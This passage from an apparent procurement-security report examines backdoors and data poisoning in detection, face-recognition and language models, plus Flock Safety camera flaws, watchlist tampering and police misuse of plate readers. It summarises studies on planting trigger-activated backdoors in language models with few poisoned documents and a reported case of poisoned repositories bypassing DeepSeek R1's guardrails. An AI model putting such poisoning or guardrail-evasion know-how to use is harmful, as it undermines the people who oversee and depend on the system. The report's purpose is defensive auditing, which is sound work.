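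One detector, Faster R-CNN, resisted attacks that only poisoned its training data, even when 3% of the data was poisoned. When the attacker also altered the loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training, the attack's average success rate rose to as much as 94%.

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on traffic signs. The tests used photographs of real signs with a small blue square attached as the trigger. The table gives the share of these signs that each detector missed. The middle column shows the best result from three methods that only poison the data.

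| Detector | Poisoned data only | Control of training as well |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 15% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 8% | 62% |
| DINO | 70% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 51% | 66% |

Poisoning the data was much less effective here than in the T-shirt experiment, probably because a shirt covers a large part of a person, while the square was at most 24 pixels wide in training. Both studies suggest that whoever runs the training deserves more scrutiny from buyers than whoever supplies a batch of pictures. The backdoors that Dunnett and colleagues planted by controlling the training reduced the detectors' ordinary accuracy by one to six points, which would be hard to notice without a clean copy for comparison.

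A tester who knows the trigger can still miss the backdoor by trying it in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on images with a trigger patch always in the top left corner, and the patch activated the backdoor only about 4% of the time on average when they moved it around the image. They then designed an attack without this weakness. It uses photographs of an ordinary mug from several angles, pasted into the training images at many sizes and positions.

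Attackers have more places to hide a backdoor in a face recognition system because it usually chains several models together. One finds the face, another checks that it isn't a photograph or mask, and a third converts it into numbers for matching. In *SoK*, a study led by researchers at the French security company Thales, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks on 20 such combinations and concluded that a backdoor in a single model is enough to compromise the whole system.

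In one version, an accomplice with a clean record enrols while wearing the trigger, such as a pair of glasses. Anyone who later wears the same glasses can match the accomplice's record. The researchers added their triggers to images digitally, so real glasses might work less well. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) lists make-up and hats as other possible triggers. Border staff can block this version by making people remove glasses and hats when they enrol. That would not help if the backdoor were in the model that detects photographs and masks, because an attacker could then hold up a picture of someone who had enrolled honestly.

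### How little poison is enough

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. Developers used to assume so, which would make large models harder to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

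With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Gibberish is easy to teach, so a subtler behaviour might need more documents.

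Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned training data. They trained a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German. The trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

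The explanation they propose is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training can link the German to either. Without clean data it mostly links it to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without German leave the name as the only remaining explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

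L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

In the formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why very large numbers of poisoned examples can work without clean data.

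The same effect appeared in a small image classifier. The poisoned data consisted of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The model learned to call those digits 7 whenever the patch was present, but did the same for only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised that share to 60.5%. So a supplier that tests each contractor's images separately may find little wrong with a batch that becomes dangerous once the batches are combined.

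The figure of 250 documents does not apply to a plate reader, which learns from different data and can respond only to triggers its camera can see. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacked a vision model trained on pictures and captions, the kind used to search images in ordinary language. The attack's success rate levelled off at 35 poisoned examples per target image, though noisier data required more. In *BadBone* (2026), 1,000 poisoned images gave a pre-trained vision model a backdoor that worked 98.6% of the time, and using 10,000 lowered the rate to 91.4%.

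None of these vision studies repeats Souly and colleagues' comparison across much larger training sets, and Clarke and colleagues' classifier is much smaller than a commercial face matcher. The studies are still reason enough to reject a supplier's assurance that only a fraction of a percent of its data came from untrusted sources. The language-model results apply more directly to tools that summarise case files. Banerjee and Aarne report a real 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails.

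So little poisoned data is hard to find by sampling. If 250 of a million training images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would need to look at about 12,000 images to raise that chance to 95%, and they would have to recognise a poisoned image when they saw it.

### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

The official baseline is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cybersecurity centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It advises organisations to record the source of each piece of training data, and every change to it, in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. Developers should store a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Anyone who revises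 the data should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit the database.

Hashes are particularly useful for images from the web. Large public image collections are often just lists of web addresses, and some of the websites have lapsed. An attacker can buy an abandoned site and replace its pictures, so people who later download the collection get different images from the ones its curators saw. According to the guidance, buying enough sites for this attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A developer who compares each download with the original hash can discard the replacements.

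A hash can't show that the original data was accurate. If an annotator mislabels a picture before anyone signs the file, the signature will still be valid. The agencies also recommend asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This covers only compromises the supplier knows about, so a supplier can truthfully certify it after checking very little. A contract should therefore also require the supplier to disclose what checks it ran and the results.

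The guidance also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples if there are few of them. Later experiments undermine this advice. Souly and colleagues found that 20 times as much clean text made no difference when they mixed the poison in at random, and Clarke and colleagues found that adding similar clean data made things worse. Training on clean data after the poisoning did weaken Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but slowly and unevenly. Buyers should not give a supplier credit in a tender for dilution alone.

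Records are more useful when the buyer has an inventory of each product's components. The inventory should list the pre-trained model and its version, the datasets, the companies that labelled the data and fine-tuned the model, and the hash of the delivered file. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular pre-trained model, a police force can look up which of its systems use that model instead of waiting for each supplier to answer. A supplier that does not know what went into a model it downloaded should have to write "unknown", since a blank entry could be mistaken for an absence of risk.

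### Checking the annotators

Background checks are hard to apply to freelance annotators who may work for only a few days. The FBI's background check requirement may not cover annotators who see only a city's own camera images. A background check is also a poor predictor of whether someone will later accept a bribe.

Limiting what one annotator can do is probably more effective. The supplier can assign images at random so that no annotator chooses which vehicles to label. It can also crop out anything the task doesn't need, record which account produced each label, and mix in images whose correct labels it already knows.

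Having a second person label some of the images catches both carelessness and sabotage, though it may not show which is which. Suppose one annotator has deliberately mislabelled 250 pictures in a set of a million, and a second person independently labels 5% of the set. The check will turn up 12 or 13 of the false labels. If annotators also make honest mistakes on 1% of images, it will turn up about 500 of those. To separate the two, somebody has to sort the errors by annotator account and look for a shared feature, such as the same bumper sticker in every picture.

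Data from one contractor can also carry an accidental marker, such as a border or file format that no other source uses. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data, because a model could learn to treat them as a trigger. They have not tested this, but it takes little effort.

### Inspecting the finished model

A police force should keep a trusted set of test images that it collected and labelled itself and has never given to the supplier. Testing each new version on these images, including any retrained version, will expose sabotage and ordinary decline. The multi-agency guidance also calls for a fresh test whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. It suggests that abrupt changes in performance point to an attack and gradual ones to drift, a mismatch between the model and current conditions that develops as the world changes. A backdoor,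 however, may cause no change in performance until someone uses it.

Specialists can search a model directly for backdoor triggers. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that looks for accessories used as triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. Such a search is worth paying for in a border system, but finding no trigger doesn't prove that the model has none.

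An analyst can also look for a backdoor by running a second detector, built on a different pre-trained model, on a sample of live footage. If one detector repeatedly misses people whom the other detects, the analyst can check whether those people were wearing or carrying the same thing. This method can reveal a backdoor only after somebody has used its trigger.

These checks depend on a contractual right to inspect. The contract should give an independent tester access to the model file, the training records and the people who did the training, on the supplier's premises if secrecy requires it. It should also bind subcontractors. If a small city can't get such terms from a large supplier, it could buy jointly with other cities or accept one shared inspection.

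Fine-tuning a model on clean images may not remove a backdoor. When Dunnett and colleagues tried to remove theirs this way with 50 or 100 images, the trigger still hid more than 40% of marked signs in most cases. It is safer to return to an earlier trusted version or retrain from a clean starting point, but the original supplier may be unable or unwilling to do so. Being able to change supplier is therefore a security measure. The buyer needs the right to export images, labels and watchlists in a format that other products can read, and enough notice to keep the old system running in the meantime. The replacement also needs an inventory, because it may contain the same pre-trained model.

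### The watchlist

Someone who can edit a watchlist can evade detection without putting a backdoor in the model. A thief could delete his van from a vehicle watchlist, or keep his name on a face watchlist but swap the photograph, so that the system ignores him and flags someone else. Testing the model won't reveal either change, because the model is working properly.

Honest mistakes have the same effect, as when missing digits led police in Minnesota to box in a journalist's car. Each entry should record who requested it, the case it belongs to, how certain the information is and when it expires. A second person should approve any entry that could lead to an armed stop. Deletions need similar care because nobody notices a missing alert. The system can notify the officer who requested an entry whenever someone else changes or removes it.

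The force should also compare the working list with its sources every day and match each addition, alteration and deletion with an authorised request. Counting the entries would miss the replacement of one plate with another. A hash of the whole list would reveal any change, but it wouldn't distinguish unauthorised changes from the frequent legitimate ones on a busy list. Copies in patrol cars need a signature so that the terminal can reject a forged list, and a time stamp so that it can warn officers about an old one. Officers using an old list might stop an owner who has just got a stolen car back.

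Police can test the whole chain by adding one of their own vehicles to the watchlist, driving it past a camera and checking that the alert arrives. This reveals whether the list has stopped updating, but it will not detect the deletion of a single entry elsewhere. A daily comparison of the list with a source agency's records will not detect false entries in those records, so the agencies that supply entries need the same controls.

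### Systems that learn from their own results

Predictive-policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved. Its forecasts prompt patrols, and records from those patrols can feed into later forecasts, so an early imbalance can grow even without an attacker.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records happen to show 55 offences in district A and 45 in district B. Each week residents report ten offences in each district. The software sends a spare patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds five further offences wherever it goes. The patrol goes to A every week, and after 20 weeks the records show 355 offences in A and 245 in B, so the gap has grown from 10 to 110. The software's forecast looks better each week, although the two districts still have the same amount of crime.

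Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk of feedback loops and deal with any that remain, but the Act gives no method or limit. It is also unclear whether this duty covers a product that stays fixed while in use but that the supplier retrains every few months on new police records, even though this creates the same loop. Software that forecasts where crime will happen, but not who will offend or become a victim, is probably outside Annex III, so a buyer who wants this protection will have to write it into the contract.

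One remedy is to train only on offences that residents report. In the example, the totals after 20 weeks would be 255 and 245, and the original imbalance would matter less every week. Reports are also biased, because people who distrust the police may not call them. Reports also miss offences such as drug dealing that patrols usually discover. A force can also send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they find with the forecast. That takes officers away from the places the software recommends, but without some such comparison the force can't tell whether the forecasts reflect where crime happens or where police have already patrolled.

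Recognition systems can develop the same problem if a supplier uses officers' decisions as training labels. When an officer accepts a wrong face match, the software's mistake becomes a training example for the next version. The supplier should train only on identities established in some other way, such as by fingerprints.

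## Securing cameras, edge computers and networks

A supplier may check its training data and models carefully but still run the models on unguarded devices beside a road. Roadside cameras are among the easiest parts of a surveillance system to reach, as are edge computers, which process images near the cameras instead of in a data centre. Flock Safety, which runs the largest plate-reader network in the United States, is an unusually well-documented case. Outsiders published three sets of findings about its devices between November 2025 and September 2026, and the company has answered its critics at length. Its rivals have had less scrutiny, so these findings do not show that Flock Safety's cameras are worse than theirs.

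### Three disclosures in a year

The security researcher Jon Gaines examined plate readers, gunshot detectors and edge computers he had obtained second-hand. *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) reported 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known software flaws. Other accounts give different totals, such as 51 on the website SimeonOnSecurity. CVELogic's *flocksafety CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* has only 15 published records. Some of the others may have been waiting for MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the CVE system, which was still reviewing part of the research in November 2025.

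The following month, a reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone through a Flock Safety camera that required no password. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* counted at least 60 such cameras, which were Condor models that follow people and can zoom in on faces. Anyone who found their web pages could also download 30 days of recordings, read log files and change settings. The YouTuber Benn Jordan discovered the exposed cameras, and he and Gaines located many of them with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

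In September 2026, a group calling itself stegan0gram took down a Flock license plate reader above a road and copied nearly everything stored in it. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), a joint investigation by 404 Media and WIRED, first reported the theft. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the clips were one or two seconds each, and that logs covering about 21 days recorded 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. The nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets published the files. The security researcher Micah Lee downloaded them the same day and found more flaws.

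### Which flaws needed physical access

Flock Safety's main defence has been that an attacker would need to get hold of a device. Its *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) made this argument in May 2025 about the first few flaws. The alert called them minor and said the company had "not at this time determined a need to remediate devices currently deployed", although it also promised software updates. In its November reply to the white paper, Flock Safety (2025) went further, saying that exploiting the flaws required both physical access and intimate knowledge of the hardware.

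The CVE records can be used to test that reply. Each describes a flaw, and most include a severity score from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale. The table sorts the 15 published records by what an attacker would need, judging by their descriptions.

| What the attacker needs | Flaws | Records | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device itself | Open debugging connections, readable code, fixed passwords, an unlocked or unprotected start-up process | 10 | 2.0 to 7.5 |
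| Software copied from any one device | Secret keys written into apps | 3 | 6.2 to 9.8 |
| A connection to the same local or Wi-Fi network | An administrative interface with no login, test Wi-Fi credentials left in the product | 2 | 7.5 and 9.8 |

Flock Safety's reply fits the ten records in the first row but not MITRE's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025), which describes an administrative interface that lets someone on the same network take control of the device without a password. The US agency CISA scored this flaw 9.8. The description had been public for five weeks when the company published its November reply. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59409* (2025) covers the Wi-Fi credentials, which developers had used for testing and left in the finished plate readers.

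Privacy Guides' *Researchers Expose Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Cameras* (2025) mentions that pressing buttons on the device can give full access to it. If the Wi-Fi connection becomes available only after someone presses them, a wireless attacker would also have to climb up to the camera first. The attacker could then work from a parked car, while the camera stayed on its pole and looked normal.

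The secrets in the middle row are a bigger problem for the company's argument. An attacker needs only one device, perhaps bought second-hand, to find them, and may then be able to use them against other devices without physical access.

Buyers should read the descriptions of a supplier's flaws before ranking them by score. CISA marked two flaws in the start-up process of an edge computer as open to attack over a network, although both involve altering the device's software, which would normally require handling it. Tenable's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025) lists a similar flaw in the plate readers, an open debugging connection, as having a physical attack route and gives it a lower score. Radical Notion's *Flock Safety Vulnerabilities* reports that none of the 15 flaws is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have exploited. That is mildly reassuring, but a break-in at a single roadside camera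 could easily go unnoticed.

Equipment in a locked police station is hard for an attacker to reach. *Federal Insecurity*, by the critics at Have I Been Flocked, says that attacking a camera on a public road takes only "YouTube and a ladder". A specification for roadside equipment should assume that some of it will be stolen, and should limit what thieves can gain from it.

### Secrets shared between cameras

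When a developer writes a password or key into an app, every device that runs the app holds the same secret. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59407* (2025) describes a Flock Safety app that contained a private key and the password protecting it. Two other Flock Safety apps contained a login secret and a key to a monitoring service. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59405*, such a secret "should never be embedded directly in client-side software".

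Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, found another example in the September files. The camera had its own credentials for Flock Safety's servers, which is good practice. However, it obtained them by sending the servers its hardware address, an identifier that isn't meant to be secret, and a key written into its software. Lee presumes that anyone with the key could request any camera's credentials, but did not test this because connecting to the servers without permission would be illegal.

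If Lee is right, someone could pose as a camera and perhaps submit false readings, though nobody has shown that the servers would accept them. Chris Castaldo, the company's head of security, says that no intruder ever reached its cloud through a stolen camera. A former Secret Service cybercrime expert quoted in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026) also saw no sign of a wider compromise. All the public evidence is consistent with these accounts, but it can't settle whether the built-in key would have worked, since nobody is known to have used it.

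A buyer can require each camera to create its own private key inside a security chip that never releases it. The supplier's servers should issue credentials only to a device that proves it holds that key, and the supplier should be able to cancel one camera's access without affecting the rest. If a city's 300 cameras share a key, one theft means changing the key on all of them, and any that are offline that day may be locked out. If each camera has its own key, the city only has to cancel one. The supplier has to keep a register of keys and a secure process for replacing them, but this is a modest amount of work by comparison.

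To check this, an independent tester can take two cameras from the supplier's ordinary stock and look for identical secrets in their software. The tester then tries to use what is stored on the first camera to get the second camera's credentials from the supplier's test servers. The contract has to authorise this explicitly, for the same legal reason that stopped Lee.

### Keys stored beside the footage

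Encryption protects a stolen camera's footage only if the thief doesn't also get the key. Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, explains that an unencrypted part of the September camera's storage contained a key that unlocked many of its videos and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage remained encrypted, however.

Flock Safety had told customers that footage on its cameras was protected. *About Flock Safety ALPR Privacy and Ethics Factsheet*, on the website of Westfield, Indiana, describes footage as encrypted throughout its life and removed from the camera after upload. The May 2025 alert also said that a person with physical access still could not get at footage, because it stayed on the device so briefly. Yet the clips in the stolen camera total between 7.5 and 15 hours of video. The logs average about 2,400 vehicles a day, so if the camera recorded one clip per vehicle,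 it was holding more than 11 days of traffic. The camera may have kept clips for longer than the stills it uploaded, but that difference would matter little to a driver who appears in a clip.

One way to avoid the problem is public-key encryption, in which one key locks the data and a different, private key unlocks it. The camera holds only the locking key, and the private key stays on the server. A thief who copies everything in the camera can't open images it has already locked, although an intruder who controls a working camera could still watch new ones. But technicians can't view old footage at the roadside, and the camera can't analyse it again. If either is needed, the camera should keep the private key in a security chip that releases it only to approved software.

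The buyer can test whether a thief could recover images from a stolen camera. A tester removes a camera without warning after it has been working for at least a week, then has five days to recover images. The specification should require that the tester recover none. The tester should also report the age of the oldest file on the camera, encrypted or not, because that shows whether the camera deletes footage on schedule.

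### An operating system without support

The stolen camera ran Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. Its label dated the last standard set of security patches to June 2018, although Flock Safety had built this version of the software in June 2025. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also dated from 2017. Lee identified two published flaws that could probably give an attacker full control, but had no camera to test them on.

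Castaldo (2026) had replied to this kind of criticism in March, in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*. The company modifies Android heavily and removes functions that a camera doesn't need, such as text messages. It also backports patches, which means rewriting newer fixes to work on the old version. Backporting weakens Lee's inference a little, because it lets a company fix individual flaws without changing the date on the label, but it doesn't show that Flock Safety fixed these two.

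Castaldo also said that a device behind the earlier claims had missed its updates because it had never been deployed. That can't explain the September camera, which had been mounted above a road and still had the 2018 label.

Buyers may be unable to replace a camera's operating system after purchase. The processors in these cameras support only certain versions of Android, as Castaldo points out, so a camera's useful life depends partly on the chip maker. A specification should require support from the makers of both the chip and the operating system for the whole contract. If the supplier intends to write its own patches, it should list every published flaw that affects the device, with the date of its fix or the reason it doesn't apply. An independent tester can then pick ten flaws from the list and try to exploit them on a delivered camera. This takes more skill than reading the label,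 but it is fairer to a supplier that patches properly.

Flock Safety is keeping the old system on its first-generation plate readers. In *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026), the company says it has installed a hardened version and will backport patches for as long as the cameras remain in service. That may be reasonable, since replacing thousands of working cameras is expensive and the company has engineers who know this version well. But customers must depend on one company's diligence, and they need the list of fixes to judge how diligent it is.

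### Administrative pages without a login

In March, Castaldo gave a plausible explanation for the exposed Condor cameras. They normally connect through a private mobile network, but in 2025 a mobile carrier moved a small number of them to the public one, which made the diagnostic pages that technicians use visible to anyone. The company worked with the carrier to correct the error, built a way to detect a recurrence, and added a username and password to the pages.

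The carrier's misconfiguration made those pages public, and it mattered so much because they had no login of their own. The designers had chosen to rely on the private network to keep strangers out.

Castaldo also played down what a stranger could do, writing that the pages gave no way to control the cameras or to delete or alter recordings, and that viewers saw nothing more than they would have seen standing underneath. The first claim doesn't directly contradict 404 Media, which reported that outsiders could change settings but didn't report that they could steer a camera or erase its recordings. The second is much harder to defend, because someone standing in a park can't download the previous 30 days of footage, and people nearby would notice them. One exposed camera followed a man on rollerblades in Brookhaven, Georgia, until he appeared on another camera further down the path, and Jordan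 used footage from the exposed cameras to identify particular people.

The specification should require a login on every administrative interface, whatever network it is on, and require the supplier to turn off debugging functions before delivery. Each technician needs a separate account, because a shared password is another secret that a thief can use everywhere.

None of a camera's services should respond to requests from the open internet, and every administrative service should reject users on the private network who don't have an account. A tester can check both requirements. The buyer should repeat the internet check every month and after any change of carrier or contract, because a camera that passes when it is installed can become exposed later, as may have happened with the Condor cameras.

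That check needs a complete list of the cameras, with their locations, owners, software versions and network addresses. The list is easy to neglect. According to the Institute for Justice, officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, could not establish in October 2026 who owned several Flock Safety cameras there or whether anyone had access to their data.

### Secure boot and its limits

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed by its maker. The processor begins with a small program that nobody can alter, which checks the signature on the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the camera is running. If an attacker has changed a program in the chain, its signature no longer matches and the camera will not start it.

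MITRE's *CVE-2025-59408* (2025) covers a Flock Safety edge computer that shipped with secure boot disabled. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59404* (2025) adds that its bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, was unlocked, which let an attacker bypass Android's checks. An attacker with such a computer could install software that copies the video or ignores one vehicle but otherwise works normally. The attacker would achieve the same effect as a backdoor in the model without having to poison the training data.

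In September 2026, after its annual penetration test, the company announced that it had added secure boot to its older plate readers. Castaldo said this solved the problem of thieves getting at images stored on the camera. Secure boot should help a great deal against anyone who has to run altered software to reach the images. It would not stop someone from reading an unencrypted part of the storage directly, because that doesn't involve starting the camera. A thief could still use any key left there. The announcement mentions only plate readers, so a buyer of the edge computers should ask about those separately.

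A specification should require secure boot, a locked bootloader and rollback protection on every device. Without rollback protection, an attacker could install an old version of the software with a known flaw, because the maker's signature on it would still be valid. A laboratory can easily test a camera by making a harmless change to its system software, confirming that the camera won't start, and then repeating the attempt with a genuine but outdated version.

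### What to keep on the pole

A camera that only takes pictures has less to steal than one that also reads and matches plates. The September camera was between the two: it detected vehicles, plates and people, then selected and cropped useful frames, but Flock Safety's servers appeared to read the plates. Investigators tested the recovered clips and found people in 11 of them, all riding motorcycles. If they used the camera's own detector, a thief would have that model too, but not the one that reads the characters, which would be more useful for making a rim like SPAR.

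Reading plates in the cloud lets the supplier correct the model in one place, but the camera has to send an image of every passing car, and alerts stop if the connection fails. A camera that reads plates and checks them against a watchlist itself can keep working through an outage. It can also discard readings that don't match, which protects innocent drivers better than promises about how a central database will be handled.

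Such a camera needs a copy of the watchlist, which a gang could steal. Storing hashes instead of plate numbers does little to protect the list, because there are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, and one modern graphics card can hash them all within minutes. The watchlist needs encryption, with the key stored in a security chip.

Reading plates in the cloud is probably the better choice for most streets with a reliable connection. A border crossing that must keep working during an outage needs local processing, but the computer can sit in a locked building, with only the cameras on poles.

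Whichever design the buyer chooses, the camera should delete each image as soon as the server confirms receipt. It still needs to store images during outages. At 2,400 vehicles a day, a three-day limit would expose up to 7,200 vehicle records to a thief, and a 30-day limit up to 72,000. Three days is enough for a technician to repair most faults. Keeping more can also harm the service. The stolen camera's logs contained over 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-size images when the storage was already full.

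### Separating the networks

Separate networks still help, even though the Condor cameras show that they can fail. A camera has no reason to contact other cameras or the city's payroll system, so the network can let it open connections only to a few named servers and block all incoming connections. An intruder who takes over one camera then has to break through another barrier to reach anything else. This is somewhat less convenient for technicians, who have to connect through a controlled gateway instead of directly.

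A tester can check this by plugging a laptop into the cable at the base of a pole, or connecting it through a camera's mobile SIM card, and recording everything it can reach. The laptop should reach only the named servers, and those servers should reject it because it doesn't have a camera's private key. The city should also receive an alert when somebody unplugs a camera or opens its case. A SIM card should stop working automatically if it is moved to a different device.

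### One national network or many local ones

Flock Safety owns its cameras and updates them centrally, so customers have no patches to install. The company had more than 20 security engineers in March 2026 and planned to hire ten more, which no small town could match. Marrapese's scans suggest that many owners who manage their own cameras never update them or change the default password. But a flaw at a national supplier, or the theft of an account it uses to release updates, can affect every town it serves at once.

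Suppose 100 towns run their own systems, and each has a 5% chance of a serious break-in every year. On average, five towns a year lose their data. If they all move to one supplier with a 1% chance of a break-in, the average falls to one town a year. But a single break-in then means all 100 towns lose their data at once, and the attacker can follow a car from one town to the next. A database that large also attracts foreign intelligence services that would not bother with a single town, so the chance of a break-in may rise above 1%.

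The towns can get much of the benefit of both arrangements by sharing the software and updates but not the data. Each town keeps its own database, encrypted with its own key, and police from other towns send a request instead of searching it directly. Searches take longer, and someone in each town has to manage the key. To track a stolen car that crosses a town boundary every few minutes, the towns can share the short list of wanted plates and return only the matches, so the records of everyone else's journeys stay in each town's own database.

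## Preventing misuse by authorised users

Encryption, secure boot and separate networks help keep intruders out of a surveillance system, but they don't stop a police officer from logging in with his own account and looking up his wife's car. The server decrypts the records for him because his account is valid, and his search looks much like the ones his colleagues run all day. Fixing every flaw that outsiders found in Flock Safety's cameras would not prevent this.

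Officers once had to follow a car to learn where someone drove. In May 2025, a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, ran a single search across 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, according to Hinds, in *The Unblinking Network*. Flock Safety's FreeForm tool also lets officers search with a written description instead of a plate number, using AI to look for matching images. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat".

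### How misuse came to light

An officer in Haines City, Florida, faces criminal charges over 717 searches for his estranged wife's vehicle between September 1, 2024 and June 30, 2026. WSB-TV's *Affidavit* reports that he ran 280 of them in September 2025 alone, more than nine a day. He gave reasons for the searches ranging from road rage to drug possession, but investigators found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation. He told his supervisor about the searches himself on August 10, 2026, more than 23 months after the first one, once his wife had told him that The Washington Post had contacted her.

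The Texas search came to light much faster. The ACLU of Maine notes that the press was reporting on it before the end of the month, because journalists had obtained search logs. The deputy was looking for a woman suspected of ending her own pregnancy. Flock Safety says her family had asked police to find her as a missing person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replies that the officer still gave her suspected abortion as a reason for the search. Either way, the deputy didn't have to bypass any controls, because thousands of agencies had opened their cameras to outside searches.

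Flock Safety's staff have also used customers' cameras. In Dunwoody, Georgia, sales employees viewed a children's gymnastics room, a playground and a pool while demonstrating the product to other police departments, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. A resident, Hunyar, found out by requesting access logs going back to January 2025, and published his analysis as *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* (2026). Flock says that the city had authorised the demonstrations and that nobody was spying on children, but it agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations.

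HaveIBeenFlocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* counted 606 searches of Dunwoody's network between August and December 2025 by a company group called "Flock Intelligence", and about 294 over the year by "Flock City PD", a fictitious police department used for demonstrations. Some searches for armoured cash vans recurred every month. The site treats these as possible long-term tracking, but a salesperson reusing a favourite example would produce the same pattern. The city couldn't tell which explanation was right, because the names of the people who searched were hidden in the logs it received.

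The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of using plate readers to spy on people's locations, and later confirmed more than a dozen further cases. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists dozens of cases and says that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of them. Most emerged because a victim complained. In Milwaukee, two people typed their own plates into a public website and discovered that an officer had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. Cases that a police force finds and settles quietly are less likely to reach the press, so the list probably understates how many cases internal audits catch. An audit in Little Rock, Arkansas, caught an officer who had looked up his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times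 in 10 days.

### Logins and roles

At the beginning of August 2026, Flock Safety made all users log in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, according to its chief executive in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Codes sent by text message are a weaker form of this, because an officer can type one into a fake login page or read it out to a colleague. A phishing-resistant login instead uses a cryptographic key stored on a device. The key works only with the genuine site, and only after its owner unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN.

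Giving each user a personal key makes it harder to borrow an account. Prosecutors in Indianapolis have charged an officer who allegedly used another officer's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. If the login had required a personal key, the log would probably have shown who was really searching. But a personal key can't stop one officer from searching on behalf of another. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running 10 searches for a co-worker who had no access, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026).

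Most officers can do their jobs with less than full access. A patrol officer needs alerts about wanted vehicles but seldom needs a month of somebody's journeys. A specification could reserve historical searches for detectives and require a supervisor's approval to search other states' data or look for a person by description. An AI agent that searches on an officer's behalf should have no wider access than the officer. Milwaukee's police department withdrew most officers' access after its case. The drawback of such limits is that a patrol officer dealing with a hit-and-run at night may have to wake a detective to run a search.

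The software can also compare searches with the duty roster to find those made off duty, though detectives on call need an exception. The Haines City officer searched both on and off duty, and WQCS's *Former Fort Pierce officer arrested after alleged misuse of license plate reader* (2026) describes another Florida officer who ran most of his searches off duty.

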